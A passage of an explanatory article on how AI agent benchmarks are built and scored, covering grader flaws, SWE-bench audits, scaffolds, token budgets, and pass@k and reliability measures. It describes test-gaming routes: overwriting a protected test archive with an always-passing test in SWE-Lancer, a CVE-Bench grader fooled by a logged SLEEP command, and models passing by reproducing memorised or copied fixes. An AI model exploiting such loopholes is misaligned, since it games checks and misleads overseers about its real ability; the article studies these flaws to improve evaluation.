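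### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a three-part checklist for people who build or use agent tests. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, including whether a test's developers disclose known flaws and give statistical uncertainty.

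They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench and WebArena. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

The worst case was SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100% without completing any task. The tests were in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine, but the agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the loophole, but that doesn't mean agents used it to get their published scores.

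They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause under certain conditions and infers its contents from the delays. The grader checked only whether the pause command, `SLEEP`, appeared in the database's log, so it accepted attacks in which the database never paused. This flaw alone inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

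Two trials that take very little work would reveal two of these problems. The first is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. This would have caught the 38% in τ-bench. The second is to run a program that carries out a known solution, which should pass every task. This finds tasks that nobody can pass, provided that the known solution is correct.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

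OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each problem, and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026, progress on these had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the problems.

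OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, like the one that requires `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never asked for. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

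The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which excluded those that o3 solved reliably. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82, an honest agent could score at most about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Narrow tests make this contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the names the tests require. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly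 reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting the scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later published an audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

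The best model scored 80.3%, but only 70% of the tasks are sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some broken tests are too lenient. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that their tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. Copying may be another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

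### Would a maintainer accept the code?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with failed attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also looked at code that had passed the tests and asked whether anyone would want to use it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could merge into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four also had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The issues had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours, so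 the agent's code might still have saved time.

Four passing solutions is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on either project. The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

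METR used that 68% as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even so, the models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their automatic test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which are the faults the tests were supposed to catch.

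The study may be unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap for current agents could be quite different.

METR also had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a failed change for only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that most of the hard problems have flawed tests. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, but the solutions that failed such tests in METR's sample may have been bad anyway. I expect wrong rejections to become more common as agents improve, because more of the solutions that reach a flawed test will be correct.

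### Why testers still use automatic graders

Human review is slow. The three experts who checked grades for Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per task, or 89 hours for 496 tasks. At that rate, reviewing the 21,730 runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would take about 3,900 hours, roughly two years of full-time work. A program can grade them at almost no cost, and can grade new runs whenever a new model comes out.

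People also disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions, as the 68% approval rate shows. A software test in a stable environment gives the same code the same grade every time. If someone finds a mistake in the test, they can correct it and regrade all the stored runs, so old and new agents are still graded by the same standard.

A flawed grader can still rank agents correctly if its error rates are the same for all agents and $a + r$ is less than 1, because the measured rate in the formula above then rises with the true one. GPT-5's jump from last to first on τ-bench suggests that error rates sometimes differ between agents.

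Combining graders can reduce grading errors. Experts disagreed with the official grade on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%) across four benchmarks that used state checks, judges or both. Vaghasiya and colleagues then built a test in which a program first checks the facts, such as whether a file exists. A language model judges only what the program can't, such as the tone of a message, and cannot overrule a failed check. The combined grader agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, though the team measured this on its own benchmark.

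Language models can also help find bad tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had two models check τ-bench's airline tasks for flaws. Of the 25 flawed tasks that people had identified, GPT-5 found 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. But GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks in total and Claude flagged 33, so someone still had to check which flags were justified.

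## How much of a score comes from the scaffold and the compute budget?

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, and changing any of them can reorder a ranking. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index of several benchmarks when run at its highest reasoning setting. At a lower setting, it tied with the other leading models at 62 points, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

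*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. A tester can rewrite the instructions, add tools, let the agent keep notes, raise the token budget or allow several attempts. If $S(m,s,b)$ is again the expected success rate of model $m$ with scaffold $s$ and budget $b$, elicitation is a search for

$$S^{*}(m) = \max_{s,\,b}\, S(m,s,b).$$

Nobody can try every scaffold, so a measured score is a lower bound on $S^{*}$, apart from chance and grading errors. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't find a way to bring it out.

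Trying many scaffolds and reporting the best result can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, whichever scaffold it uses. The scores will typically land within about 5 points of 50%, but the highest will be around 59%. The tester can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

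### Nine models on nine benchmarks

Few people had compared many models in the same scaffold before *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Only two of its nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of its models in one scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and their colleagues built software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time to run a benchmark from weeks to hours. Their 21,730 runs covered four fields.

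| Field | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Using the web | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode |
| Customer service | τ-bench (airline tasks) |

The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced the expensive Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. The models are now all at least a year old, so the study's findings about testing are more useful than its ranking.

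On Online Mind2Web, the team tried two scaffolds. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for all models therefore gives one company's models an advantage.

GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run on the whole benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of the effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also use different models, so the scaffold probably accounts for only part of the difference in cost.

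The team also wrote a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with scaffolds that other researchers had built for particular benchmarks. With the same models, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. The team could not make the comparison on a third benchmark, τ-bench, because the specialised scaffold's instructions contained some of the benchmark's tasks.

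The team compared high reasoning with low or no reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell with high reasoning in 21 of them. In their abstract, they describe this as a reduction in most cases, but the 21 include ties. If reasoning effort made no difference, chance would lower accuracy in about half the comparisons, or 18 of 36. So 21 is weak evidence that more reasoning hurts, though it suggests the extra reasoning didn't help much in these tests. For the Claude models, "high" also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 3,000 words.

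### Accuracy for the money

Suppose a company is considering three agents. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | 40% |
| B | $1.00 | 60% |
| C | $1.50 | 55% |

Agent B is cheaper and more accurate than agent C, so a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy has no reason to choose C. Agents A and B are on the *cost and accuracy frontier*, also known as the Pareto frontier, because no alternative beats either on one count without losing on the other. If a success is worth $v$ dollars more than a failure, B's extra 20 percentage points of accuracy over A are worth $0.2v$ dollars per task and cost 80 cents, so B is the better choice when $v$ is more than 4 dollars.

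A buyer can also split tasks between A and B. If each gets half, the average cost is 60 cents and the success rate is 50%. A fourth agent that costs 60 cents and succeeds 48% of the time would be worse than this mixture, even though neither A nor B alone is both cheaper and more successful. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw the frontier as straight lines between the best agents. It starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can choose not to use an agent.

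On average, less than a third of the models tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive option was on it in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini with low effort were on it in four each. A frontier drawn this way always includes the agent with the most successes per dollar, even if it fails most tasks, so Gemini 2.0 Flash could be on it often without being especially accurate. Its input tokens cost 10 cents per million, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1.

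Frontiers can also go out of date when prices change, even if the agents don't. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. With the same discount, agent C would cost 30 cents per task and join the frontier. Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids this problem, and it put Opus 4.1 on the frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, rather than one. But token counts don't measure what buyers pay, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model.

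### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied much larger budgets in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). The study covers cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI gave each model a series of increasing token budgets and plotted its performance. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

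On two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, performance rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose by about 22% when the budget reached 5 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI reported that agents solved about 8% of its own cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Small token budgets mostly cut off long tasks. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, an exercise in attacking a simulated network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

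AISI describes the relationship between the time a task takes a person and the tokens an agent uses as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. It also says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. These statements are hard to reconcile if the exponent describes how tokens grow with time, because even an exponent of 1 would mean the hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens, rather than around a thousand times as many.

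The token budget has a large effect on how capable agents appear. For its cyber tasks, AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks the model should complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would double it about every 2.9 months, but this conversion is rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

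The trend gets steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For example, in a hypothetical suite of 100 tasks, the small budget is enough for only the 50 short tasks, and the large budget is enough for all 100.

| Model | Short tasks (50) | Medium tasks (30) | Long tasks (20) | Score, small budget | Score, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 49% |
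| Newer | 90% | 70% | 50% | 45% | 76% |

The newer model leads by 27 points with the large budget but by only 5 with the small one, because the small budget runs out before either model can finish a longer task.

AISI found that newer models solve harder tasks, succeed at them more consistently, and solve some tasks with fewer tokens. The first two changes make a larger budget more valuable, as in the example. The third makes it less valuable, because a model that needs fewer tokens loses less when the budget is small. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of the tasks, depending on the suite.

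Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, because it can use the remaining budget to fix the mistakes it finds. An agent that keeps repeating a failed approach gains little. On HealthBench, a healthcare test where agents get little feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Kapoor and colleagues, who often found no benefit from more reasoning, because they changed how much a model reasons, while AISI changed how long a whole run could last. The runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used about 2.5 billion tokens in total, an average of roughly 115,000 per run, which is less than a twentieth of AISI's 2.5 million. AISI's models were also newer.

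Large token budgets are expensive, which limits who can run such tests. At the $15 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1, a 50-million-token run would cost at least $750 without discounts for repeated text. At that price, running each of AISI's 78 cyber tasks once would cost at least $58,500 if every run used its full budget. All the runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* together cost about $40,000. AISI is looking for ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

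### ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. The standard scaffold is deliberately simple and is the same for every company's models. It shows the model the state of a puzzle game, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and lets the model carry notes forward.

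OpenAI had examined this scaffold in the summer, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history when the history grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. On the public games, this raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

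The scaffold also changes which model ranks first. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 in the table below is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists the best score for each model.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points with the standard scaffold and trails it by 2 with the adapted ones. The adapted scores are all so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the models, so the standard scaffold is now the most informative test of the three.

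In the September results for the original GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort affected scores much more with the standard scaffold than with the adapted one. With the standard scaffold, ARC Prize measured scores from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapted scaffold, scores at all six settings were between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the lowest from a run with reasoning effort set to "none". Every adapted run was also cheaper than every standard run, so no standard run is on the cost and accuracy frontier.

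With the standard scaffold, maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest setting at $26,098, while the setting with no reasoning cost $49,791. A model that understands a game sooner probably needs fewer moves, which would save more than the extra reasoning costs.

Comparing a standard-scaffold score with a later adapted-scaffold score exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first used the standard scaffold and the second used the adapted one. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% score in its claims about artificial general intelligence.

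### A fixed scaffold or the best one?

The main argument for a fixed scaffold is that it makes comparisons fairer. If two models get the same tools, instructions and budget, the difference between their scores comes from the models and chance, at least for that setup. If each model has its own scaffold, a higher score may only show that one company's engineers spent more time on their scaffold.

A tailored scaffold can also contain much of the solution. With a hand-designed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one in tests with Duke University, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's ability to handle something new, without help from people who have already studied the games. Its human testers also had no software for writing and running code, so an agent with such software has an advantage over them.

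Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, so a scaffold that deletes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. The Online Mind2Web results also suggest that a shared scaffold can be unfair, since either scaffold would have favoured one company. A tester could run every model in several fixed scaffolds to see whether the ranking stays the same, but the cost would rise in proportion to the number of scaffolds.

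The case for using the best scaffold is strongest when testers want to know what a determined person could do with a model. A criminal trying to break into a network won't keep to a tester's token limit or minimal scaffold. A low score from a weak setup is dangerous here because it may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. Testers can only try to get close to the upper limit of a model's ability, because someone else may later find a better scaffold, even though people sometimes call the best result an upper bound.

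On ARC-AGI-3, a custom scaffold produced scores far above the official ones. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights. This is good evidence that the model already had the ability, but the score is somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score.

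The ARC Prize competition limits hardware and time but lets entrants choose the model and scaffold. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It used a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses about each game. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices rather than any single one, so the scaffold probably explains only part of the score. Results from a contest like this show what skilled engineers can achieve with a fixed amount of computing, but they don't establish which model is best.

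A company that wants to buy an agent needs yet another test, one that matches how it will use the agent. If it plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own products, whose memory settings match those of the adapted scaffold, the result with the standard scaffold may greatly understate the performance it will get. If it has its own scaffold and will spend at most a dollar per task, neither of ARC Prize's setups matches, and it should test the candidates in its own scaffold with that limit.

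## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

Even with the same model, scaffold and budget, an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 in 57%. But Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs and failed 147 in all 20, while Kimi passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time.

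Two measures bring out this difference. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a run at task $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$, independently of other runs, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

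When $k=1$, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where software tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues added pass^k in τ-bench because a customer service agent should handle the same request correctly however the conversation goes.

### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose two agents each average 60% on 100 tasks. Agent A always passes the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of passing each task.

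| | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 0.6⁴ = 13% | 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% |

Agent B is better for work that a program can check and that does no harm when it fails, such as fixing a bug in a copy of the code. The user can run it up to four times, stopping when a fix passes the tests. This solves 97 of 100 tasks with an average of 1.6 runs each. Agent A would need 2.2 runs on average and solve only 60. A majority vote can also help Agent B if its answers are easy to compare. In five runs, most of its answers are correct 68% of the time.

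For refunds, agent A is usually better. An airline can't process the same refund four times and keep the best result, but it can find out which 40 kinds of request agent A gets wrong and send those to its staff. Agent A will then handle the rest without mistakes. This wouldn't work with agent B, which may fail at any request. Until someone has identified the kinds of request agent A gets wrong, though, the two agents fail equally often, and the airline has no reason to prefer either.

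These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with an average success rate of $S$ has a pass^k between $S^k$ and $S$. At a 60% success rate, pass^4 can be anywhere from 13% to 60%, but at 99% it can only be from 96% to 99%. The difference between the two agents therefore matters less over a few runs when accuracy is high. It matters again over 100 runs, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 37% and pass^100 can be anywhere from there to 99%.

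### Estimating both from the same runs

A tester doesn't know $p_t$, only that $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded. For one task, with $k$ no larger than $n$, the unbiased estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The formulas count groups of $k$ runs. Suppose three of five runs succeeded and $k=2$. The five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%.

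Squaring the observed success rate, which here gives $(3/5)^2 = 36\%$, overestimates pass^2 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this happens because squaring lets one lucky run count more than once. For example, an agent that passes a task half the time will pass it twice in a row 25% of the time, but squaring its observed success rate over two runs gives 37.5% on average.

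Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Agents A and B have the same overall average, so raising that average to the fourth power would give 13% for both and hide the difference.

Li and colleagues chose the shortcut for pass^k because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. They report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it passed only 68 of 507 tasks (13.4%) in all 20 runs. Their 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 equals 241 of 507, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula. The counts of tasks passed in all 20 runs are easier to compare.

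| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the number of tasks it passed in every run was almost three times as high. Kimi-K3 is most like agent B and passed 94% of the tasks at least once. Even 20 successes in 20 runs don't prove that an agent will always succeed at a task, since an agent with a 95% chance of success in each run would have such a streak 36% of the time.

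Some of the variation comes from sources other than the agents. As in τ-bench, the simulated customer varies between runs, and it can also get a fact wrong. Li and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the connection to the model drops.

An agent's consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work, has groups of tasks labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and gives agents three attempts at each task. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it passed each task on either all three attempts or none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the "stop" tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

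Comparing the two measures can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu examined Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Its success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the field, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

pass^k can miss smaller improvements of this kind. If an agent goes from one success in three runs to two, its pass^3 stays at zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change.

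### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. A useful agent should also cope when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently, and detect when its work may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues drew on how engineers judge safety in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures of reliability, grouped into four dimensions. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

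| Dimension | Measure | How the study calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs at task $t$ that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs use each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
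| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher stated confidence |
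| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of tasks with violations (0.25, 0.5 or 1) |

The outcome measure is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if four of five runs succeed, and 0 if half succeed.

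An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Another agent might report 50% confidence whenever it succeeds and 20% whenever it fails. Those figures are poorly calibrated, but a user could rely on them to separate every success from every failure.

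The overall score is the average of three of the four dimensions:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{consistency}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{predictability}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{robustness}}\right).$$

Consistency is itself the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, and the action score is the average of the two action measures. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The overall score excludes safety.

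The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent ran five times on each of the 165 public GAIA questions and each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an audit had found free of errors. Where possible, the team set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Some variation still remains, for example because a server rounds numbers slightly differently when it handles many requests at once.

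GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. To test robustness to faults, the team's software made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, most often through timeouts and server errors. For the environment test, it renamed fields and changed formats, so that `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for rule violations.

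### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

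Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The drop was largest on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a completely different web search. In τ-bench, the rules and tools give an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

Newer models, especially Claude models, gave more realistic confidence estimates on average. They also got better at telling successes from failures on τ-bench, though from a low level, but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse. Keeping only the results that an agent rated with the most confidence would have raised accuracy noticeably for just two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The 26 tasks are also a small sample for this purpose, since an agent that passes 80% of them has only about five failures to recognise.

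In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, still covered the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the dashboard had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 17% to 80%. Robustness to faults was at or near 1.00 for most agents, while robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where guessing would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent had one of the two lowest discrimination scores.

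The fault test was milder than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests. According to the study's pseudocode, the software around a tool makes up to three attempts to recover before it shows the agent an error, and these have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly an 80% chance of seeing none. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a tool that stays broken.

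The rewordings also have flaws. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording mentions both France and Paris, which gives away the first steps of the answer. If other rewordings lost information instead, some of the drop in accuracy would be due to GPT-4o's omissions rather than the agents' sensitivity to wording.

### What the scores reward

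An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. An agent that gave up immediately on every task and reported 0% confidence would get full marks for both consistency and predictability. On Princeton's dashboard, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. Consistency is a reasonable measure of whether a user can expect the same result again, but a high score is good only if accuracy is high too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting the two together.

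*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, uses a different measure, pass^k divided by the success rate. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds, so an agent gets no credit for failing consistently. With $k=3$, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. But an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.81, so the ratio also rises with accuracy.

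Measuring outcome consistency with few runs overestimates it. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, its true consistency on that task is 0, but five runs can't split evenly between passes and failures, so the measured value is never 0.

| Successes in 5 runs | Probability | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|
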